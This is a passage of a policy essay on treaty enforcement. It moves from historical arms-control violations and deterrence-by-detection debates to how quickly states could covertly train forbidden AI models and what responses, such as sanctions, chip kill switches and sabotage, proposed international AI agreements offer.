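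On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate duty to declare its nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in August, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

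The American and Israeli bombing in 2025 badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it also left inspectors able to see much less of the programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The two countries attacked again within nine months, which suggests they did not think the first attack had settled the matter. Snapback allowed UN sanctions to return without the risk of a Security Council veto, but a government still had to trigger it, and the three European governments waited about six years after Iran first exceeded the nuclear deal's limits.

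### What the 2018 study found

Koch and colleagues compared Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles from 1919 to 1935, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq, and North Korea up to 2009. In all four cases the violation was beyond dispute and the argument went on for years, so they could follow each side's moves. Their twelve questions cover the violator's government and aims, the treaty's weak points, how clear the violation was, how the other states responded, and why they succeeded or failed.

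The treaty's enforcers did not prevent the violation in any of the cases, and only the dispute over the radar ended in peaceful compliance. The study concludes that authoritarian governments cheat more readily than democracies, that states are more likely to break agreements forced on them, and that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce than those with many members. American allies doubted that the radar mattered much, and Koch and colleagues think these allies would not have held out for six years if they had belonged to the ABM Treaty. In the 1920s Germany exploited the differences between France, which wanted strict enforcement, and Britain, which had some sympathy for German complaints. When Hitler openly rejected the disarmament clauses in 1935, France and Britain agreed with each other but only protested.

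Four cases only weakly support such general conclusions. The finding about bilateral agreements is based mainly on the radar case, and the INF dispute, another between Washington and Moscow over a bilateral treaty, ended badly a year after the study appeared. The finding about authoritarian governments fits poorly with the German case, since the Weimar Republic was a democracy. Showing that dictatorships cheat more often would also have required counting the agreements that dictatorships and democracies kept.

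The National Institute for Public Policy, which published the study, has long been sceptical of arms control. Colin Gray, whose "paradox" the study endorses as possibly true, helped to found the institute. The US Defense Department funded the study. "After Detection, What?" recommends replacing Reagan's motto "trust but verify" with "verify but still don't trust", and doubts that the ABM Treaty or the SALT agreements did much for American security. This outlook may have led it to give firmness more credit than Gorbachev for the end of the radar dispute. But it also reports evidence against that view, namely that the United States threatened no specific penalty over the radar and that its most effective response was probably steady diplomatic pressure.

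They also want a permanent "red team" of officials to work out how a treaty partner might cheat, starting before the government decides whether to negotiate. The Reagan administration created a similar team in 1982, a year before it discovered the radar. Its task was to find ways the Soviet Union might evade American verification, so its work would not have given Reagan a response to a violation that American satellites had already found.

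### The violations nobody committed

All five disputes began after deterrence had failed. Suppose a hundred governments are tempted to cheat, and perhaps ten do so if they expect a strong response, but ninety if they expect a weak one. A historian who studies only the violations will see failed deterrence in both cases, even though strong responses prevent most of the cheating in the first. Successful deterrence is hard to study because a government that decides against cheating has little reason to leave a record of having considered it.

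Koch and colleagues reply that few arms control agreements of the past century escaped violation. But a treaty that one party has broken once may still have prevented other violations. Carlucci's report on the Krasnoyarsk radar also mentions eight other new Soviet radars of the same type outside Moscow, all legal. The Soviet Union may have placed those eight correctly because it feared an American reaction, or because the legal sites were convenient. It broke the rule at the one place where the legal site was very expensive, which suggests that the treaty's influence was real but limited.

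The responses are also hard to compare because governments chose them partly according to how dangerous the violator was. The United States invaded Iraq and bombed Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. It considered bombing North Korea in 1994, when a war could have devastated Seoul, but negotiated instead. The Soviet Union and Russia could both have destroyed the United States, which relied on diplomacy with the first and left a treaty with the second. Comparing force with diplomacy in these cases therefore also means comparing weaker states with stronger ones. The success of diplomacy over the Soviet radar does not show that it would have worked with Saddam Hussein, and the invasion of Iraq is no guide to dealing with a nuclear power.

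## Whether detection has value without punishment

In most of these disputes, governments detected the violation and then struggled to respond. If that is typical, Iklé's argument suggests they should spend less on finding violations and more on preparing to respond. But detection may also prevent violations, or limit the harm they do, even with little or no punishment.

### Exposure as a deterrent

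Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020), in *Deterrence by Detection*, argue that China and Russia are less likely to attack a neighbour if they know that others are constantly watching and can publicise what they see. Writing for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, they propose a fleet of 92 surveillance drones, half for the western Pacific and half for Europe, which would cost about $1.4 billion a year to operate. The drones would be easy to spot, which they consider an advantage. If an opponent interfered with one, that would be evidence of hostile intent.

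They expect exposure to hurt an aggressor in two ways. Its reputation would suffer, and its attack might fail because the defenders had time to prepare. The second depends on what the defenders do. They write that Chinese or Russian leaders might hold back if drones could detect aggression early and clearly enough "to spur an effective response". Only the damage to reputation needs no further action, and Iklé had already called world opinion a weak penalty.

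In his National Institute for Public Policy essay *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, Trachtenberg (2026) calls deterrence by detection "a mirage". His main evidence is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Beforehand, the American government released satellite photographs and an unusual amount of secret intelligence about the Russian troops on the border, and news organisations published their likely invasion routes. American officials hoped this would help prevent a war, but Russia invaded anyway. Trachtenberg adds that exposing the Krasnoyarsk radar did nothing to deter the Soviet Union from cheating, and that Russia kept deploying its illegal cruise missile after the United States exposed it.

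Ukraine is poor evidence that punishment would have worked better. The United States had also threatened severe sanctions, and three days before the invasion Putin said he expected them. Exposure and the threat of punishment failed together, against a leader who wanted Ukraine badly enough to accept both. (Trachtenberg's own view is that Washington should have imposed sanctions earlier and shown more resolve.)

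Successes are just as hard to establish. In November 2022 the United States publicised intelligence that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and no attack followed. Frank McKenzie, a retired general who had commanded American forces in the Middle East, and his co-author Bilal Saab cite this as a case of deterrence by detection. But Iran may never have decided to attack. In a 2021 piece for CSIS, another Washington research institute, Emily Harding argued that the idea had two critical flaws, a lack of technical capability and a lack of credible will to respond. Better drones would fix the lack of capability but not the lack of will.

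A better argument for exposure comes from the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who held that a high chance of discovery makes a violation less valuable, and so deters it "regardless of the prospect of sanctions". This is true when the violator's gain depends on secrecy. A surprise attack, for example, is worth much less if the victim knows it is coming. But the argument does not apply to the Krasnoyarsk radar, which would have worked just as well under American satellite surveillance.

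### Violations that nobody planned

Iklé was writing about a government that weighs the consequences and decides to cheat. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think such governments are uncommon. They think states more often break a treaty because its wording is ambiguous, because they are unable to do what they promised, or because the promised changes take time. For example, four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help. Detecting this failure was useful because it showed who needed help, and punishing those countries would not have produced the figures.

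Chayes and Chayes also give reasons why states would normally comply. Officials have little time to reassess the pros and cons of every obligation, so they tend to follow the established rule. Governments have usually negotiated a treaty to suit their interests before they sign it, and they feel some duty to keep their promises. Chayes and Chayes don't claim to have measured how often states comply, and they ask how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

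Critics call this approach the managerial school, because it treats a violation as a problem for the parties to manage together. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They compare the managerial scholars to a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after losing three-quarters of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier music by Haydn.

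The equivalent of musical difficulty is what they call depth of cooperation, or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5 percent cut needs the threat of only two periods of punishment, in which both countries return to high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

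They then look at real agreements to see whether deep ones also have strong enforcement.

| Agreement | What it asked and how states enforced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Allowed a 40 percent increase in land-based missiles with several warheads | Limits close to what both sides had planned |
| Montreal Protocol | Cuts in chemicals, most of which came before ratification | Little reason to cheat |
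| Rules of eleven fisheries commissions | Limits on fishing, with weak enforcement | Widespread problems, often caused by rich countries |
| Oil pollution rules, 1954–78 | Limits on discharges from tankers, with weak penalties | Discharges at least three times the legal limit |
| Oil pollution rules after 1978 | Expensive new tanks, with detention in port for violators | Almost perfect compliance |
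| World Trade Organization | Deeper cuts in trade barriers, with almost automatic permission to retaliate | Agreement that states might otherwise have refused |

The oil pollution rules are the most useful case for judging the value of detection. Governments had found it hard to catch tankers discharging oil at sea. From 1978 they required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector could check in port. They could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Managerial scholars credit the improvement to easier inspection, while Downs and colleagues stress detention. Since both changed together, we cannot tell from this case how well inspection would have worked alone. But owners had a strong financial reason to avoid fitting the tanks, so inspection alone would probably not have been enough.

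The evidence from arms control is less clear. The 1991 START treaty cut long-range nuclear warheads by about 40 percent and had no provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues admit that START and the INF Treaty look deep, but they doubt that the cuts were as demanding as they seem, because the Soviet political system was disappearing. Their doubt is reasonable, but it shows how hard their theory is to test. A treaty's depth depends on what a state would have done without it, and a critic can nearly always argue that a state that complied wanted to do so anyway.

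Even if most violations are innocent, routinely tolerating them can encourage deliberate ones. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to American speed limits, which the police rarely enforce against drivers going slightly too fast. But they also report that the Soviet Union had built earlier radars as much as 400 kilometres inside its border, arguably too far, and that the United States did not react. Some observers thought the lack of reaction contributed to the Soviet decision to build another radar even further inside, at Krasnoyarsk.

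### Reassuring a willing partner

Some states want to keep an agreement but fear that the other side will break it. Finkelstein wrote that good inspections could foster "a climate of confidence" between such states, and a simple game shows how that confidence could keep both in compliance. Suppose two countries each decide whether to comply with an arms treaty or secretly build more weapons. The table gives one country's payoffs in two versions of the game. The other country's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

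| What the countries do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 4 | 3 |
| This country cheats, the other complies | 3 | 4 |
| Both cheat | 2 | 2 |
| This country complies, the other cheats | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, a country does best by complying if the other complies. But complying alone is the worst outcome, so a country will cheat if it thinks the other is too likely to cheat. If q is the chance that the other country complies, complying is worth 4q on average and cheating is worth 2 + q, so complying is better when q is above two-thirds. A country that is only 60 percent confident that its partner will comply will therefore break a treaty it would prefer to keep.

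Inspections can change this without anyone threatening a punishment. Suppose they catch a cheating partner half the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the country's confidence rises from 60 to 75 percent, and it complies. Even inspections that catch cheating only a little more than a quarter of the time would be enough. If the inspections find cheating, the country stops complying and raises its own payoff from 0 to 2, which takes very little political will.

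In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by cheating whatever the other does. If it knows that its partner is complying, it learns only that cheating will bring a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Information can still help if the two countries play the game repeatedly. As the political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes, scholars who use this model think it helps by making reciprocity or reputation work. In other words, a country complies now because its partner could find out that it had cheated and respond by treating it differently later, whether or not anyone calls that response a punishment.

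Governments don't know which game they are in. A state that signed in good faith and one that signed in order to cheat can make the same speeches. Accepting inspectors is some evidence of good faith, but refusing them is weak evidence of bad faith, because a state may have other reasons to refuse. Khrushchev apparently feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness. A government might also misjudge a partner whose aims change under a new leader, since inspections are better evidence of what the partner is doing now than of what it will want in five years.

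How much to spend on monitoring and enforcement also depends on which game the countries are in. If both mainly want reassurance, modest monitoring may be enough, and loud threats of punishment could make each more suspicious. If either faces a prisoner's dilemma, the same monitoring won't deter it from cheating unless detection leads to a response.

### Protection after a warning

A country that discovers a violation can also protect itself. It might move its forces, strengthen its defences or stop observing the treaty's limits. These steps need much less political will than sanctions or an arms race, because the country itself benefits from them and can usually take them alone.

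Protection deters a violator if it removes enough of the gain in time. Suppose a violation takes 2 units of effort and would bring a gain of 10 units. The victim has a 90 percent chance of discovering it and always acts on the warning. If the victim's defences then remove the whole gain, the violator gains only 1 unit on average, so the violation is not worthwhile. If they remove half, the average gain is 5.5 units, so the violator is not deterred, although the defences still limit the harm.

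Iklé's cheater could expect to end up no worse off if he was caught, but that depends on what he spent on the attempt. A violator that spends years and a lot of money on a programme that its rival then neutralises is worse off than if it had never started. Detection without punishment therefore helps most against violations that are expensive and slow. If the violation is cheap, or the gain arrives before the victim can react, the warning may only reduce the damage.

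The value of warning also depends on who has to act on it. Mahnken and colleagues want earlier warning so that the United States can bring up forces before China or Russia seizes a neighbour's territory. The neighbour would readily prepare for an invasion, but the United States would have to send forces across an ocean towards a nuclear power, and a violator could reasonably doubt that it would. For an ally that depends on American help, warning may be worth much less than it seems if the United States lacks the resolve to respond.

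Leaving an agreement is simplest when it has only two members. In a larger treaty, a country that stops complying in response to a violation may hurt members that have complied. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, whom Downs and colleagues quote, doubts that states will often retaliate this way, because they cannot aim the harm at the violator and may not hurt it enough to change its behaviour. Detaining a tanker avoids this problem because the ship's operator bears the cost and other shipowners can carry on as before.

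Trachtenberg accepts that disclosure has uses of this kind. He thinks sharing intelligence about Russia helped keep the NATO allies united after the invasion, and he cites American officials who said publishing it had forced Russia to change its tactics. Neither effect prevented the attack on Ukraine, but both could have made it less successful.

### What the evidence on crime shows

Research on crime seems to contradict Iklé. *Five Things About Deterrence* (NIJ, 2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler (2024) likewise ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Perhaps governments, like criminals, care more about being caught than about the punishment.

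Much of this rests on the work of the criminologist Daniel Nagin. His *Deterrence* reviews five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. One found no apparent effect from Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, which threatened much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with criminal records. Another found almost no drop in crime among young people in Florida when they turned 18 and faced adult courts. A third found that Californians who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than those of a similar group, a modest effect for such a large penalty.

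Short punishments can work well if they are likely. In a randomised trial, people with unpaid court fines were much more willing to pay when they faced a high chance of a short time in jail. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin sees the name as a reminder that certainty "must result in a distasteful consequence" to deter anyone.

That condition makes the finding hard to carry over to states. Police who catch a burglar identify him, take him into custody and hand him to a court that exists to deal with such cases. In treaty terms, an arrest combines detection with the start of a response. Nagin himself describes punishment as a series of probabilities, starting with arrest and followed by conviction. A seismologist who identifies a secret bomb test provides only the detection.

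Police and judges are also paid to enforce the law, and they rarely have to decide whether a particular burglar is worth pursuing. An injured state has to decide each time whether to respond, and it bears much of the burden itself. A great power accused of a violation can also do something very close to threatening its enforcers with war and vetoing its own trial, which a burglar normally cannot do.

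Someone who is arrested can also lose a job, friends and the respect of relatives before any trial, and Nagin thinks this may help explain why the certainty of being caught matters so much. A government that depends on foreign investment or good relations with its neighbours might fear exposure in a similar way. But a violator whose allies don't care, or whose citizens admire it for defying foreigners, has much less to lose.

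None of these studies shows that arrests would deter criminals if courts released everyone unpunished. In a model of how to divide money between police and prisons, Durlauf and Nagin multiply the chance of capture by the length of the sentence, so the product is zero when the sentence is zero, however many police there are. Visible patrols can deter people before anyone commits a crime, and Mahnken and colleagues hope drones will deter in the same way. But surveillance drones can't stop an invasion the way a patrolling officer can stop a burglary; they can only report it.

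The finding about severity probably carries over better. Lengthening a long prison sentence seems to deter little additional crime, and threatening a heavier penalty may also do little to deter a violator that doubts it will be punished at all. The research on crime therefore supports spending on detection only where somebody is ready to impose a penalty.

### When a response is unlikely

If governments are unlikely to punish a violation, the value of detecting it depends on what the violator wants and what the victim can do alone.

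Detection is most useful as a deterrent when publicity would spoil the violation. A government preparing a surprise attack has good reason to fear exposure even if it expects no sanctions. But the victim must be able to use the warning, and a strong attacker may go ahead even after losing surprise, as happened in Ukraine. Exposure alone is less of a deterrent to a government that wants a radar or the results of a bomb test, because it can keep them after the violation is known.

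Detection also helps when each party would rather comply than race as long as it believes the other will comply too. It can then prevent violations that come from fear. It can also help correct violations that come from confusion or a lack of money, if somebody offers clarification or help. A low chance of punishment matters little in these cases because the parties don't comply out of fear of punishment.

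A victim that cannot count on other governments needs to be able to protect itself against a determined violator. It can deter a violation if it would discover the violation early and could easily take away most of the gain. If it can take away only part of the gain, detection is still worthwhile as a way to limit the damage, but the victim should expect the violation to happen.

Detection has the least value when a violator wants the forbidden capability for its own sake, doesn't mind who knows, and can get it before anyone can react. More sensors would then document the violation better but wouldn't prevent it. For that, the victim would need a faster or more certain response, or an agreement that makes the violation take longer.

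## How fast an AI violation becomes irreversible

A state that secretly trains a forbidden AI model may finish before anyone can react. How long other governments have to stop it depends on how much computation the model needs, how many chips the state has, and whether it must build a data centre first.

### Why nobody can take back a trained model

The Soviet Union could settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute by tearing down the radar while American satellites watched. Destroying a trained model is harder to verify because the model is a file that can easily be copied. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers spread the weights across many chips and regularly save them. A government that had deleted every copy could not prove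 it to its rivals, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Tamper-proof records of the training run would not rule out a secret copy of the weights. Someone might still recover the weights from physical signals that a chip gives off as it works, and this would be much easier for the developer, which has the chips in its own building, than for an outside spy. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic way to prove that a company's outputs come from a version of a model that has "unlearned" certain data, but it does not cover physical deletion of the old weights. Inspectors might use a similar proof to check which model a monitored chip is running, but they could not use it to rule out a copy stored on a disconnected drive.

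Iklé's cheater also kept the measurements from a secret bomb test, which nobody could take back. But its engineers still had to turn those measurements into weapons, whereas a finished AI model is ready to use. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If other governments closed the data centre after training finished, the violator could still use the model, though probably on a smaller scale.

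The injured party's main restorative response would therefore be to train an equivalent model, much as the United States could have resumed nuclear testing. That may restore the balance between rivals who signed because they feared falling behind. If they signed because they thought such a model could cause a catastrophe, a second one would add to the danger. Governments could instead search small clusters for signs that anyone was running the forbidden model. Barnett considers this much harder than restricting training, and someone might have smuggled the weights out before the search began.

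### The time condition

To deny the violator its gain, governments have to stop the run before the model is finished. Let D be the time they take to detect the violation, J the time they take to judge the evidence, and A the time they take to act. If T is the time from the start of the violation to the finished model, they succeed only if

D + J + A < T.

This is the "effective" verification standard, with the deadline set by training. In past disputes, J alone could be very long. For example, the Reagan administration took about a year and a half to call the Krasnoyarsk radar a definite violation.

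A training run can be much shorter than that. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip that several proposals use as a yardstick, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large cluster spend some of their time waiting for data. If each averages 40 percent of its peak rate, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a thousand chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days.

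| Operations in the run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

The rows cover the range of compute thresholds under discussion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them set a compute ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans at every mental task.

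These times could be shorter. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, and chips that spend half their time on useful work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. A violator could also start from an existing model. The same proposal bans further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations, which 1,000 chips would reach in three days even at the table's slower rate. The times could also be longer, because the table assumes a single run that works the first time. A developer would normally need trial runs before it and more training after it, which would give other governments longer to notice.

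### What satellites would see

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

Sites of different sizes differ mainly in their cooling. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need the kind of cooling towers that normally serve much larger buildings. A thousand chips need only cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. If the violator is trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

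Suppose 10²⁴ operations are enough to train the model that an agreement is meant to prevent. A 1,000-chip site could train it in a month, and satellites would probably miss the site. They would probably find a 10,000-chip site, but it could finish in three days. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, members would update their register of chips every 90 days, which is long enough for 10,000 chips to complete about thirty such runs.

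Governments have more time to respond when a model takes more computation to train. If training takes 10²⁶ operations, a violator with 10,000 chips would need 290 days. Governments that detected the run after 60 days and spent 90 days arguing about the evidence would still have 140 days to act. But with 100,000 chips, the run would have finished a month before they detected it.

### Acting before the run starts

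Building a data centre usually takes longer than a short training run. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months. xAI's *Our gigafactory* gives the same figure for its Colossus site, which the AI company then doubled to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives around 15 months for other large training clusters. For one-gigawatt sites, a hundred times the size that satellites reliably find, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years.

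Suppose a violator takes four months to build a 10,000-chip site and then three days to reach 10²⁴ operations. If satellites photograph the cooling towers halfway through construction, other governments have 63 days to judge the evidence and act. If they notice only when the chips start drawing power, they have three days at most. When a forbidden model needs so little computation, the time to respond is while the violator is gathering chips or building the site. The ABM Treaty restricted large radars for a similar reason.

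A government that acts this early has weaker evidence, since a half-built data centre could have many legitimate uses. Scher and colleagues partly solve this by making undeclared chips a violation in themselves. Their agreement bans clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities and requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. An inspector who found 1,000 undeclared chips would have proof of a breach before any training began. But governments might find it harder to win public support for a strong response to undeclared chips than to a dangerous model.

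A violator that already has the chips does not need to build anything. Scher and colleagues would let monitored data centres keep running existing models, so a government could expel the inspectors and start a forbidden run there. *Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China slow AI development together. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates the breakdown of such a deal as a bigger risk than a covert project. In an open breakdown, D and J would be close to zero, but the other side would still have only until the end of the run to act.

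Scher and colleagues accept this danger so that countries can keep their AI chips. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but countries would lose the benefits of the AI systems they already have.

### Falling compute requirements

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A violator with 10,000 chips could then finish in 32 days instead of 290. It could also take the full 290 days and use only about 1,100 chips, few enough that satellites would probably miss the site. At the fastest rate, one year of progress would let 10,000 chips finish in about five days.

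A ceiling well below the dangerous level gives some protection, because governments can respond to a clear breach long before the violator has a dangerous model. If such a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train and the ceiling is 10²⁴, a violator with 10,000 chips breaks the agreement on the third day but does not finish the model until day 290. Scher and colleagues chose their ceiling partly to leave room for better algorithms. But a hundredfold margin would last only about four years if the number of operations needed fell threefold a year, and little more than one year if it fell sixtyfold. Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is, and Barnett warns that governments may find out only after a developer has passed it.

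The parties could keep lowering the ceiling, but inspectors would then have to find smaller sites among many more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well. Without that restriction, they think a tolerable inspection system could last only a few years.

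More computing power can shorten the window for a response even if algorithms do not improve. In the pause that Gan models, one country starts six months behind, and the leader has to detect a secret advance and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, catching up would take the follower 12 months. It takes longer than six because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After a year of compliance the follower would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between them has not changed. A leader that takes ten months to detect a violation could therefore respond in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

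### How much one illegal run is worth

A single violation may bring little lasting advantage. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader. But the leader restarts when the pause ends and, less than four months later, is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research moves at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace.

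Other evidence also suggests that one run might not be decisive. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Finke, so a secret Chinese run might at first only close the gap. A run that barely exceeded a low ceiling might produce nothing new. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download.

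Gan's result depends on the leader's large advantage in research. If the two countries started level, the cheater would be ahead at once, and the other country would have no research advantage to help it catch up. A short lead could also be enough for a violator that planned to use the model immediately, for example in a cyberattack. A model that could do AI research by itself might help the violator extend its lead, perhaps by more than Gan allows for.

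The argument also assumes that the harm lies in falling behind. Scher and colleagues fear that a sufficiently capable model could kill everyone, whichever country built it, so they think nobody can be allowed to build one. A government that shares this fear could not remedy a violation by overtaking the violator later. It would have to stop the training run before the model was finished.

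## Responses available under proposed AI agreements

A government that learns of a forbidden training run may have only days or weeks to stop it. Researchers have written in detail about how it might learn of the run, but much less about what it could do next. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set enforcement aside and assume that governments already have strong political will to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation, leaving open what should trigger a response and who would settle disputes.

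Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include a device that could stop a violator, either a kill switch or a licence that chips need in order to keep working. One of the six is a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. By contrast, the measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* all help inspectors find chips or check what the chips are doing. A list of devices also doesn't settle who would switch off a violator's chips, or on what evidence.

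The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, goes further and has whole articles on enforcement. Another proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), can work without a treaty. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangers them. "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM against critics.

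The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Response | Who discusses it | Who has to decide | How soon it could stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of reputation | Finke | Foreign governments, companies and voters | It would not |
| Refusal of training permits | Scher and colleagues | The United States or China, alone | It would not stop a secret run |
| Sanctions, visa bans and chip export controls | Scher and colleagues | Each government alone, or a joint council | Months or years, if at all |
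| Chips that need permission to run | Scher and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart | Any government that holds a key | Minutes to weeks |
| Sabotage or force | Scher and colleagues; Hendrycks and Khoja | Any government, alone | Hours to weeks, after long preparation |

### Reputation and lost privileges

Finke assumes that countries will have no technical means of switching off each other's AI data centres. Great powers would then face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. No council has to approve damage to a country's reputation, so nobody can veto it, but it would not interrupt a training run. The violator could also dispute the evidence throughout the run.

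Finke writes that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, but he is unsure that they will. A violator whose secret model let it produce more of what it needed at home would care less about its trading partners' opinion. The reputational penalty might therefore shrink as the gain from cheating grew. Reputation seems more likely to restrain a government considering a small breach than a large one.

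Members of an agreement also have privileges to lose. Under the MIRI draft, they could keep their AI chips and run existing models under supervision, while countries outside the agreement would have no right to either. Members could also carry out medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, with written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country's inspectors could block a run. If the United States caught China running a secret project, it could block every medium-sized Chinese run the same day, without anyone else's consent. But China could do the same to American companies, and a government already training something larger in secret would have little reason to wait for approval of a medium-sized run.

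An injured party can usually leave a treaty, as the United States left the INF Treaty. The MIRI draft makes leaving very unattractive, because a withdrawing member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. The rule is meant to stop a country from leaving to race, but it applies equally to a country that leaves because another member cheated. An injured government would probably rely instead on its general right to suspend a treaty after a material breach. Even then, it would be answering one dangerous training run by starting another, a threat that neither side could find credible in Gan's most dangerous scenario.

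### Sanctions and chip export controls

In the MIRI draft, trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council normally come before any use of force. The United States and China could each veto Security Council action against themselves, though individual governments could still impose their own sanctions. But 10,000 chips can finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in three days, and a visa ban would take much longer than that to change anyone's mind.

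Export controls would have more effect on the violator's next model. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that very few companies can make advanced AI chips or supply what goes into them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the fast memory the processors use. If these companies' home governments cooperated, the United States could cut China off from most new chips. None of the companies is Chinese, so China could not easily threaten the United States in the same way.

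The threat of cutting off chip sales is weaker against China because the United States already restricts them. It tightened the limits just before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A country that will be short of chips whether or not it cheats loses little by cheating. Washington could lift the controls when an agreement began and threaten to restore them, but China could then stockpile chips. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips even before a ban, to keep some unmonitored computing power after it.

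### Chips that stop without permission

In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues describe two ways to build the response into the chips. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. Alternatively, every new AI chip could have a lock that shuts it down unless several countries approve its continued use. They also suggest placing important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. They left all of these ideas out of the treaty text, for which they chose "minimal deterrence methods".

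A lock on the chips helps when governments hesitate. With a weekly licence, for example, the chips stop if one of the countries does not renew it, even if the others are still arguing about the evidence. However, the licence has to expire before the violator can finish its run. A weekly licence would easily interrupt a run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes 10,000 chips 290 days, but the same chips could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, between one renewal and the next.

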